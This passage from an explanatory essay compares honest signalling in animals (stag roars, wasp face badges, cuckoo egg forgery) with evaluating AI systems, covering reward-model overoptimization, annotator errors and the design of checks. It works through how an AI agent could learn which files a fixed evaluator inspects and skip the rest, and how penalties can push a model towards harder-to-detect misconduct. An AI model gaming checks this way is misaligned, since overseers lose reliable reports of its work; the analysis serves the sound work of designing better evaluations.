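The low larynx of deer may well have spread this way, though nobody observed it. Black-and-white colobus monkeys exaggerate their size even more than deer do. The formants in their roars correspond to a vocal tract of about 29 cm, but the real one measures 7 or 8 cm. The monkeys don't move the larynx when they roar, but they do inflate an air sac in the throat, and *Black and white colobus monkey (Colobus guereza) roars as a source of both honest and exaggerated information about body mass* (2006) suggests that the air sac produces the exaggeration. Among the monkeys, body mass still predicts the spacing of the formants. Even a nearly fourfold exaggeration does little harm to a listener if every sender exaggerates about equally.

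Exaggeration harms some listeners more than others. A hind choosing between stags only needs to know which is larger, but a stag deciding whether to fight has to compare his rival with himself. If he doesn't allow for the exaggeration, he may retreat from a stag his own size. Pisanski and Reby similarly expect men judging other men to suffer more from exaggerated voices than women choosing among men do.

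### Faking size by voice

People can exaggerate their size on request, so Pisanski and Reby could measure how well the exaggeration works. They asked 20 men and 20 women to speak a series of vowels in their natural voices, then again to sound physically large, and again to sound small. The speakers got no other instructions. Online listeners, 97 in the first experiment, then estimated each speaker's height.

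Listeners overestimated the height of men who were trying to sound large by 3.4 cm on average, and of women by 1.9 cm. When speakers tried to sound small, listeners underestimated their height by about 4 cm. These errors are small compared with the range of the men's real heights, which was 161 to 187 cm.

When men tried to sound large, their formants still reflected their height. Taller men lowered their formants more than shorter men did, and formants accounted for 58% of the variation in height in these exaggerated voices, more than in natural ones. This may be because men don't reach their anatomical limit in ordinary speech, so how deep they sound also depends on things other than size. Listeners judged height only slightly better from the exaggerated voices, with a correlation between real and estimated height of 0.48, compared with 0.44 for natural voices. The correlation disappeared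 when men tried to sound small. Each figure comes from fewer than 20 voices, so the exact values don't mean much, but they fit the idea that an anatomical limit keeps senders in order of size when all of them are pushing against it.

The same listeners later heard the voices again and judged whether each speaker was talking naturally, exaggerating or trying to sound small. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Oddly, the fakes they recognised were the ones that had misled them most about height. Pisanski and Reby suspected that the listeners hadn't been thinking about deception when they judged height. In a second experiment, 98 new listeners had to say whether each voice was fake immediately before estimating the speaker's height, and the errors fell by half. They were no better at spotting fakes than the first group, but they were asked while it could still affect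 their estimates. This matters for anyone who writes instructions for human evaluators.

### Wasp faces and sparrow bibs

A black spot on a wasp's face doesn't physically limit what the wasp can signal, as a stag's throat limits its roar. Biologists call a mark this easy to produce a conventional signal, and they expect it to stay honest only if receivers test it or punish bluffers.

The paper wasp *Polistes dominula* is the best-known example. Females have black markings on a yellow plate at the front of the face, and those with more broken, wavy markings tend to win fights. Rivals that have never met them use the markings to decide whether to fight them. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, measure this "brokenness" by reducing a photograph of the plate to a grid of pixels, counting the black pixels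 in each column, and taking the standard deviation of the counts. A plain yellow face scores zero, and a face with several ragged spots scores high.

Elizabeth Tibbetts and her co-workers tested the badge by altering wasps' facial markings. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) describes two possible false signals. Breaking up a weak wasp's markings makes her look like a good fighter, which might scare off rivals. Joining up a strong wasp's markings makes her look weak, which might tempt rivals into fights they will lose. Either way, a real fight shows how strong she is. The experiments found that a mismatch between a wasp's face and her behaviour can give her away and lead other wasps to punish her.

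*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports a similar experiment with a cooperative fish that has a horizontal stripe on its face. When experimenters falsified the signal by darkening the stripe, other fish attacked the owner 2.6 times as often as they attacked unaltered controls, and they started sooner. Falsifying it in the other direction, by making the stripe paler, led to 1.5 times as many attacks as controls received.

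The wasp's badge doesn't seem to work everywhere. Many queens in Spain and Italy have all-yellow faces, so the markings can't distinguish them. The badge may not be entirely conventional either. Tibbetts and colleagues report that the markings depend partly on how well the larva was fed, and that wasps with parasites have less broken facial patterns. If poor nutrition prevents a wasp from developing a strong-looking face, then the badge is kept honest partly by physical condition, not just by punishment from rivals. Other researchers have challenged the status badge in this species several times.

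The evidence is weaker for the black bib of the male house sparrow. For years textbooks presented it as the standard example of a badge of status, with bigger bibs marking more dominant birds. Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, combined 13 published studies with six unpublished data sets. On a scale close to an ordinary correlation, the average link between bib size and rank was 0.23, with a range of uncertainty from −0.01 to 0.45. The link was medium-sized in the published studies and about zero in the unpublished data, and even the published effects had shrunk towards zero over the years. Researchers hiding disappointing results can't explain the whole gap, since some of the unpublished data sets had never been used to test the idea.

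In a newer meta-analysis, Ruckman and colleagues compared colour and aggression across many animals and concluded that badges of status were the most likely explanation for the link they found. Sánchez‐Tójar and D'Amelio (2026) checked the data and code in *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status*. The literature search had missed all 13 of the published sparrow studies, and a missing pair of brackets had distorted a quarter of the effect sizes. They rechecked 11 of the 74 studies and found problems in eight. After their corrections, the average correlation was still positive, at 0.19, but the correlations varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a strong link in either direction.

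Punishment may still keep signals honest, but the evidence for honest badges that are easy to produce is weaker than the textbooks suggested. By contrast, studies have found the link between formants and body size in deer, koalas, monkeys and people.

### One explanation or several?

Maynard Smith and Harper distinguished indices, handicaps and punishment. They preferred not to call a signal a handicap if punishment kept it honest, because where punishment works, hardly anybody lies and honest signals can be sent without loss to the signaller. They thought the main thing to explain was why a receiver would take the trouble to punish.

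Fraser disagrees about punishment. He too thinks the extra cost of lying is what matters, but he says punishment supplies it. He cites the 2001 model by Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, in which animals can signal their true quality at no cost but any exaggeration is fatal. Punishing may take energy, but so does a predator's chase, and biologists still count the risk of predators among the costs of a peacock's train. Punishers may also gain from punishing, and sometimes it takes no extra effort, as when animals stop dealing with known liars.

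He leaves indices out of this, however. Roaring is hard work for a stag, but the roar is reliable because a small stag has a short throat however hard it tries.

Számadó and colleagues, who count indices as trade-offs too, accept that a physical limit can describe how a signal currently stays honest. They cite Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014) among those who treat an index as this kind of mechanism. But that description doesn't explain why evolution hasn't removed the limit. They also complain that nobody has properly tested the supposed limits. From the outside, a stag that can't lower his larynx any further looks the same as one that could but wouldn't benefit from doing so.

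Over evolutionary time they have a good point. Deer and colobus monkeys both found ways to sound larger than their ancestors presumably did, so whatever stopped those ancestors was not permanent. Over shorter periods Fraser's distinction is more useful. If the prize for winning becomes large enough, a weak wasp with a strong wasp's face may come out ahead despite the beatings. A stag with his larynx against his breastbone sounds the same however many hinds are at stake. Raising the value of approval can therefore outweigh a penalty, but it can't push a sender past a real limit. It can only give the sender more reason to look for a way around that limit, such as an air sac. Logical limits, such as a proof checker's rules, should be harder to get around than anatomical ones.

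### How large a penalty has to be

Receivers can punish a false signal only if they can check it. Lachmann and colleagues predicted that animals would rely on punishment and signals that take little effort to produce where receivers can easily verify the quality, and on signals that take a lot of effort where they can't. A wasp can test a rival's strength by fighting her, whereas a peahen will learn about a male's genes only from her chicks, if at all. Fraser thinks this is part of the answer but doubts it is all of it. For example, a parent bird can't easily check how hungry a chick is, yet the main thing that deters a well-fed chick from begging loudly may be the risk that a predator will hear it, rather than the effort of begging.

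Even when checking is possible, it deters a faker only if

d × P > G

where G is what the faker gains by faking, d is the chance of being caught, and P is everything the faker loses when caught, including the approval it would otherwise have kept. The developer who checked one report in five faced the same sum. With a gain of 10, P has to exceed 1,000 if the receiver catches only one fake in a hundred.

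P usually has a ceiling. A wasp has only one life to lose, and if that is worth 100 times what she gains from a bluff, no punishment will deter her once the chance of being caught falls below 1%. In Clark and Kimbrough's computer simulation, the ceiling was a fighter's whole stock of resources. The simulation started with 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength, 85% of them liars. Agents met in pairs, read each other's signals, and fought or fled. The winner of a fight took part of the loser's resources, and took more if the loser had lied, so punishing liars was profitable. In the harshest version, a strong winner took 75% from an honest loser and everything from a dishonest one. Punishment this severe eventually eliminated lying. Under milder penalties, some lying persisted, in amounts that varied by caste.

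In this model, a liar is punished only after losing a fight. Strong agents lose less often than weak ones, so a strong agent that pretends to be weak is less likely to be punished than a weak agent that pretends to be strong, even if both lie equally often. Deterrence therefore depends on the agent's strength as well as the size of the penalty.

Large penalties also fall on honest senders if the check makes mistakes. Let f be the chance that the receiver wrongly condemns an honest sender. If she sets the penalty just high enough to deter fakers, at G/d, an honest sender loses f × G/d on average. If she checks half as often, f and d both halve, so she has to double the penalty to keep deterring fakers, and the average loss stays the same. The loss rises if the check is worse at telling honest senders from fakers. Suppose the gain G is 10. If the receiver condemns one honest sender for every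 ten fakers she would catch in a group of the same size, each honest sender loses 1 on average. If she condemns five for every ten, each loses 5 on average, and some may decide that approval isn't worth it.

So far d has been fixed, which assumes there is only one way to fake. Suppose there are two. A crude fake gains 10, and the receiver catches it half the time. A subtle one takes more effort, so it gains only 8, but she catches it only one time in twenty. Without a penalty, the crude fake gains more. With a penalty of 30, the crude fake loses 5 on average and the subtle one still gains 6.5, so a faker who can do either will switch to the subtle one. Similarly, when developers penalise the misconduct they detect in AI training, they can favour misconduct that is harder to detect.

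To deter the subtle fake as well, the receiver would have to raise the penalty above 160, or keep it at 30 and catch more than 27% of subtle fakes. A better check is especially valuable if it doesn't depend on how the sender produced the fake. Wasps have such a check, because a rival can test a weak wasp with a strong face by fighting her, without knowing whether the face came from a paintbrush or an unusual mutation.

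## Cuckoo eggs: near-perfect forgery against unpredictable signatures

A bird with a strange egg in her nest needs to know which species will hatch from it. She has no test for this like the wasps' fights, so she has to judge by the shell.

Brood parasites are birds, including many cuckoos, that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. A host that accepts the egg often loses her own brood, so hosts that throw out foreign eggs tend to leave more young. This favors parasites whose eggs resemble the host's, because those eggs are more likely to be accepted. The egg's appearance is the signal, and the host's approval brings weeks of warmth and food.

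In many host species, each female lays the same type of egg all her life, and its colour and markings differ from those of other females' eggs. Biologists call such a pattern a signature. A parasite that copies one female's egg perfectly still has the wrong egg for most other nests. Constancy and variety are hard to combine, though. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* found that, across two African bird families, species with more variable egg traits also tended to have less consistent clutches.

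Hosts can also become less predictable by combining traits more freely. Suppose that eggs are blue or white, with large or small markings that are dark or pale. If blue eggs always have large, dark markings and white eggs always have small, pale ones, there are only two kinds of egg to forge. If the three traits vary independently, there are eight. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, measured this unpredictability as entropy. For nine traits that follow bell curves, it comes to

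H = constant + ln σ₁ + ln σ₂ + … + ln σ₉ + ½ ln(det R)

Each σ is the spread of one trait across females. The determinant of the traits' correlation matrix, det R, is 1 when no trait helps to predict another and falls towards 0 as the traits become more predictable from one another. With two traits, a correlation of 0.9 lowers entropy as much as cutting one trait's spread by 56%.

Caves and colleagues compared 12 Zambian bird species whose nests brood parasites lay eggs in with 10 related species that aren't parasitized. The hosts' eggs had higher entropy, mainly because their traits were less correlated. Parasites also seem to maintain this variation. In two populations of village weavers that had escaped their parasites, egg variation declined in less than 200 years.

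### The drongo and the African cuckoo

The African cuckoo specialises in laying its eggs in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied the two species in southern Zambia for *When perfection isn't enough* and found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests. Some looked so much like drongo eggs that the researchers overlooked them until they hatched.

To compare colours, they measured the light reflected by the background of each shell at different wavelengths and calculated how strongly it would stimulate the receptors in a bird's eye. They used peafowl receptors because peafowl and drongos have a similar kind of colour vision. They expressed the differences in units called just noticeable differences, where a value below 1 means the bird shouldn't be able to see any difference. The average cuckoo egg differed from the average drongo egg by 0.12 in hue and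 0.56 in brightness.

The researchers used software to measure the markings in photographs of the eggs, including their coverage and spread across the shell, their contrast with the background, and their number and size. Only the measure of coverage and spread differed significantly between the species, probably because blotched eggs were more common among the cuckoos. A statistical classifier that used both colour and pattern correctly identified 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

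But a drongo only has to notice that an egg isn't hers, not tell cuckoo eggs from drongo eggs in general. To test how well drongos do this, Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with another drongo's egg and watched the nest for up to four days. Where they could, they chose an egg that resembled the rest of the clutch, because drongos would have rejected nearly all randomly chosen eggs, leaving too few acceptances to learn from. The drongos still rejected 76 of the 114 eggs.

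No single feature explained the hosts' decisions well. The best predictor was the overall distance between the foreign egg and the host's own on five measures of pattern, and adding colour didn't improve the prediction. One foreign egg might have too many markings for the nest, and another might have markings with too little contrast, so a cuckoo lineage can't escape rejection by improving any one trait.

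The researchers used these results to estimate the chance of rejection at any given distance. They then drew 1,000 random pairs of real cuckoo and drongo eggs and calculated that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. When they gave every cuckoo egg the average cuckoo pattern and every drongo egg the average drongo pattern, the predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9%. The distance between the average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg is the same in both calculations, so the drop comes from removing the variation among eggs.

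Both percentages come from a simulation rather than from observed rejections. The simulation used only 28 cuckoo eggs, and distance explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. Lund and colleagues trust the gap between the percentages more than the exact values, which seems right given how wide the gap is.

The African cuckoo remains fairly common despite a rejection rate of 93.7%. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, as common cuckoos may, drongos will accept one or two of them. About four in five drongo nests fail, mostly for other reasons, so she would have roughly one fledged chick every four years. The species persists perhaps because it lives long or because drongos elsewhere are easier to fool.

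### Two kinds of error

In six of the 114 experiments, a drongo threw out one of her own eggs, and in four of those she kept the foreign one. A host can err by accepting a parasite's egg (a Type II error) or by rejecting her own (a Type I error). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose a host rejects any egg that differs from her usual one by more than some threshold. Her own eggs and foreign eggs both follow bell curves centered on the usual one, but the foreign eggs have three times the standard deviation. If she sets the threshold at two standard deviations of her own eggs, she rejects 5% of her own and accepts 50% of the foreign ones. If she halves the threshold, she accepts only 26% of the foreign eggs but rejects 32% of her own.

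The best threshold for rejecting an egg depends partly on how likely a forgery is, and hosts seem to adjust for this. The cuckoo finch is a brood parasite of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler. Female cuckoo finches look like female bishops, which are harmless weaver birds. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* (2015), Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues placed a preserved bird near each of 51 prinia nests and then swapped one of the eggs for another prinia's. The prinias were more likely to reject the foreign egg after seeing a female cuckoo finch than after seeing a male bishop. A female bishop had the same effect as the cuckoo finch, so the prinias apparently treated any bird that looked like a cuckoo finch as a warning.

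Another host of the cuckoo finch, the zitting cisticola, makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. Its eggs fall into six distinct categories. They are blue or white, with pale speckles, dark speckles or pale blotches. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped eggs in 90 cisticola nests. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs from a different category and accepted 35 of the 38 from their own.

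A host that follows this rule exactly never rejects her own eggs, because they all belong to one category. If there are n equally common categories and the parasites copy them all, a parasite's egg matches hers with probability 1/n, or about 17% with six categories. Prinia eggs vary continuously, so there is no gap between categories where a host could safely set a threshold for rejection.

The cisticolas in the experiments accepted 40% of the foreign eggs, against about 50% in the three other hosts that Dixit and colleagues tested. That small difference is misleading because the eggs available happened to match the cisticolas' category 42% of the time. To correct for this, the researchers put randomly paired host and cuckoo finch eggs into their statistical models of rejection, and estimated that cisticolas would accept 15.2% of parasitic eggs and prinias 34.7%. Only one cisticola in the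 90 experiments rejected an egg of her own. The modelled rate for that error was higher, at 11.0%, but still much lower than the rate for prinias.

There were only four host species, so something else about cisticolas could explain the result. Greater strictness alone couldn't, because it would have made the birds throw out more of their own eggs. Dixit and colleagues also used simulations to check that categories can reduce errors when total variation stays the same.

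Distinct egg types may not last, even though they help the host population. If the parasites copy only the existing types, a female that lays in-between eggs has eggs that are harder to forge, and she may raise more young. As her descendants spread, their eggs fill the gap between types that made the rule work.

### Forgers that improve and forgers that choose

Cuckoo finches are still visibly worse at mimicking their hosts' eggs than African cuckoos are, but their mimicry has changed over time. In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) compared 414 prinia eggs with 162 cuckoo finch eggs, all laid in southern Zambia between 1970 and 2020. They scored the complexity of each egg's pattern using measures such as the number of markings and how much the markings varied in size, position and direction. Prinia eggs had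 more complex patterns, and prinias tend to reject eggs that differ in complexity from their own.

Complexity across both species was about 16% higher in the eggs from 2012 to 2020 than in those from 1970 to 2002. The cuckoo finches' eggs had moved towards the prinias' older patterns, while the prinias' eggs had moved away. A classifier that used only complexity identified 72% of the older eggs correctly and 70% of the recent ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The data can't rule out a small improvement in the forgeries, and a comparison over time can't prove that the two species caused each other's changes. But if prinia eggs had stayed the same, the cuckoo finches would presumably have closed some of the gap, as a model can when its evaluator never changes.

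A parasitic bird can also fool more hosts without improving its forgery, by choosing nests where the eggs already match its own. Cuckoo finches don't seem to do this, but some common cuckoos do. In northeastern China they lay pale blue eggs in the nests of Daurian redstarts, whose females lay either blue or pink eggs. In *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023) put two extra nests beside each of 134 active redstart nests, one with blue redstart eggs and one with pink. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups, and in 20 of the 22 they chose a nest with blue eggs. Random choice among the three nests would have given about 12. Two earlier experiments with other hosts found no such preference, so not all cuckoos choose this way. When cuckoos do choose by colour, variety protects the redstarts that lay pink eggs,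 but those that lay blue eggs receive most of the cuckoo eggs.

### Hardly any check on the chick

Once a common cuckoo hatches in a reed warbler's nest, the warblers mostly stop defending against it. The chick pushes the other eggs and young out and soon grows much larger than a young warbler, yet the warblers feed it as often as they would a brood of four.

In 1998, Davies, Kilner and Noble investigated why warblers bring a cuckoo chick more food than they would bring one of their own. They first replaced a warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick. The parents fed it no more than they would feed one warbler chick, so size alone didn't explain the extra food. The cuckoo's call made the difference. A single warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood 3.6 times, and a single cuckoo chick 5.6 times. When the researchers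 played recordings of either a cuckoo chick or a warbler brood beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it at the rate they would feed a cuckoo.

Young warblers would also gain from more food, but begging for it can attract predators, and a chick that takes too much harms its own siblings. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* points out that a parasitic chick isn't related to any other chicks in the nest, so it loses little by harming them. This differential trade-off favours the wrong sender, since a parasite loses less by exaggerating than an honest chick does. However, the same paper reports that exaggerated calls reduced parental care in a species that parasites seldom use.

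Unlike an egg, a chick can also adjust its signal. Horsfield's bronze cuckoos usually grow up with fairy-wrens and hatch with a call like a fairy-wren chick's. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, when researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to thornbill nests, the chicks' calls changed until they closely resembled those of young thornbills. A chick begs repeatedly and sometimes gets food, so it has plenty of feedback to learn from, though bronze cuckoos may adjust their calls some other way.

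It seems odd that a bird able to spot a slightly mismatched egg would feed a chick that looks nothing like its own. Hosts can still recognise foreign eggs after their chicks hatch, so losing that ability doesn't explain it. In *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) put model eggs in old nests next to the nests of warblers that were already feeding young. The warblers rejected the eggs in 82% of 17 trials.

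Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks would be dangerous. A cuckoo's egg lies among the host's own eggs, but a cuckoo chick is alone in the nest, so a parent whose first brood was a cuckoo would learn to recognise the wrong chick and might reject her own chicks ever after. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts that this explains much, partly because first-time breeders in many species already reject foreign eggs, apparently without having to learn their own first. He thinks a good defence against eggs leaves little selection for recognising cuckoo chicks, because hosts that reject most cuckoo eggs rarely meet one.

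Australian gerygones fit this explanation. These small warblers accept the little bronze-cuckoo's eggs, which are dark and hard to see inside the warblers' dark nests, but researchers have filmed them throwing out live cuckoo chicks. Grim warns that such defences may be more common than textbooks suggest, because few researchers had looked for them.

### Hidden checks and random checks

A drongo can compare a forged egg with its own, but the evaluator of an AI system usually has no original to compare with the agent's work. A reviewer who already had the right repair wouldn't need the agent to write one. But evaluators can arrange to have some of the right answers. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files their agents had to review, so they knew about defects that the agents had to find. Programmers do something similar when they hold back some of a program's tests.

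A secret like this protects the evaluator only until the optimizer learns it, and every scored attempt reveals part of it. Suppose an agent has to review 40 files. The evaluator always checks the same four and passes the report if the agent has read all four. There are 91,390 ways to choose four files from 40, so the agent is unlikely to guess the right set. But it could leave out a different file on each attempt. If the report passes, the evaluator doesn't check that file, and if it fails, the file is one of the four. After 40 attempts, the agent knows which four files matter and can skip the other 36.

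A cleverer search would need fewer attempts. Each verdict has two possible outcomes, so 16 verdicts can distinguish at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets, and the agent needs at least 17 to be certain of finding the right one. If the evaluator instead reports how many of the four files the agent read, each score has five possible values and the minimum falls to eight. More detailed feedback helps train an honest agent, but it also reveals a fixed check in fewer attempts.

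Training algorithms search less methodically than this, but a run that skips only unchecked files still scores as well as a complete one. If reading files uses a limited budget, runs that skip the unchecked ones will tend to do better, and over many attempts the model may learn to read little besides the four that are checked.

Now suppose that the evaluator draws four new files at random after each review. An agent that has read half the files passes only 5% of the time:

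(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.053

The agent has to read 39 of the 40 files to pass nine times in ten. Earlier verdicts don't help it predict the next draw. The evaluator can publish the whole procedure, as long as the agent can't see which files were drawn until it has finished working. An agent that finds the list earlier is in the same position as a cuckoo that inspects the redstart's eggs before laying.

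The draw also has to be random. A hurried reviewer who says she picks files at random may mostly open short ones near the top of the list, and a model can learn that habit and exploit it on new files. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues had a similar regularity, because it always used the two simplest tests for each problem.

Random selection decides only where the evaluator looks. It makes skipping files risky for the agent because the evaluator can find out whether it opened them. If the agent reads every file and gives a persuasive but wrong account of what the code does, an evaluator who can't follow the code will approve it whichever four files she draws.

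## Paid comparisons of AI answers

An evaluator who can't say how good an answer is may still be able to tell which of two answers is better. Developers therefore often pay annotators to read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one, and they fit a reward model to thousands of these choices. The reward model's score is connected to the quality of the answers only through the annotators' judgement.

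### From choices to scores

Training needs numbers, and the annotators supply only choices. Developers therefore assume that each answer has a hidden score, *r*, and that annotators usually pick the answer with the higher one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that annotators prefer A is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is 73%, and with two points more it is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap can also be calculated from the annotators' preferences. If they prefer A four times out of five, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

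The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single score. For each comparison, its loss is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the two answers' scores differ by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when she picked the other. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss, which takes into account annotators' choices but not their reasons.

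Developers can then use the reward model in two ways. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged chatbot writes N answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a chatbot is increasingly optimized against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized chatbots against the smaller models and checked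 the results with the gold one.

The learned score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which describes how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. If *d* is the square root of KL, the gold score followed

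best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), best-of-N does best at d = 2, which means about 147 answers per prompt. It falls back to its starting point at d = 4, which would take 24 million answers per prompt. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000.

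Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers with a learned score four points above average would then have gold scores about two points above average. The improvement is half what the learned score indicates, but a higher learned score still predicts a better answer. For the gold score to fall, this relationship has to change as the scores become extreme. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were better in the labelled pairs, the reward model learns to reward length, and optimization then pushes the chatbot towards lengths at which longer answers are no longer better.

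Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned hardly anything. A KL penalty gave no better trade-off than stopping earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Similar curves have since appeared in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues on retraining the reward model with fresh human feedback. Such retraining is the closest developers come to a receiver that evolves. It slowed the divergence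 between score and quality, but each round helped less than the last.

Answer quality does not always fall as a reward model's score is optimized. A reward model that gave every answer exactly 10 points too many would still rank them all correctly, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. A reward model's errors do harm when they favour the answers that optimization is moving towards. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

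*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case in legal reasoning, though its proxy apparently did not come from paid comparisons. After training, the model cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote 86 more words per answer. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right.

More comparisons make the reward model more accurate, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the average improvement in true quality can't exceed

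σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second part of the limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. The chatbot can therefore do no better than the best compared answer that suits the prompt. The best of n draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 ln n) above the average.

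Real reward models do generalize to answers that nobody has compared, so Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment like Gao's, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and the best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M). That quantity grows by only 40% over this 500-fold increase, and doubling it from there would take about 8 billion trillion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted the results about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

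The formula also implies that optimization should stop once K reaches roughly ln(pM), because further optimization has no more information to draw on and mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

In both experiments, a model supplied the labels, which were correct by definition. Human labellers can prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want, and Gao and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their work.

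### Annotators who miss a swap

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well annotators keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

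One participant chose an answer explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised that answer's accuracy.

The 91% figure doesn't measure how many labels are unreliable, because Wu swapped the answers after the choice, and an ordinary pipeline would have recorded what the person picked. The page also showed only one answer, so people had nothing to compare it with. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 69 of the 200 explanations matched the person's original choice. Another 42 matched the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to match either. The experiment is stronger evidence against using written explanations to check labels, because many people will explain a choice they didn't make. The labels themselves still look unreliable,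 because participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

Language models don't clearly make better annotators. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected, and nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases. But when Wu pressed the models to reconsider, the typical model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

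Wu tested how much bad labels harm reward models by randomly swapping a share of the labels in a public set of 160,800 human comparisons and training models on the result. Wu measured the harm by the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in a small reward model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in a larger one.

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that annotators preferred. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%.

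The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain why the check is so insensitive. Suppose again that annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.39. If someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, A now wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.49. The reward model has lost almost two-thirds of the signal, but A still scores higher than B, and the check counts nothing else. With enough data, the order would survive until half the labels were wrong.

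In practice, swapped labels also make the order of the scores less accurate. This matters for best-of-N, which uses only the order and would be unaffected if every gap shrank by the same factor. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels. The improvement shrank as the share of swapped labels grew and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. Even the reward model trained on that noise gave its own picks higher scores as N increased. Its scores tended to rise with the length of the answer.

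Errors on close calls, where annotators presumably make most of their mistakes, harmed the small reward model more than errors on clear ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, the model disagreed with the same model trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as after swapping a random half of all labels. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps produced disagreement on 23%.

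### Good answers with a bad habit

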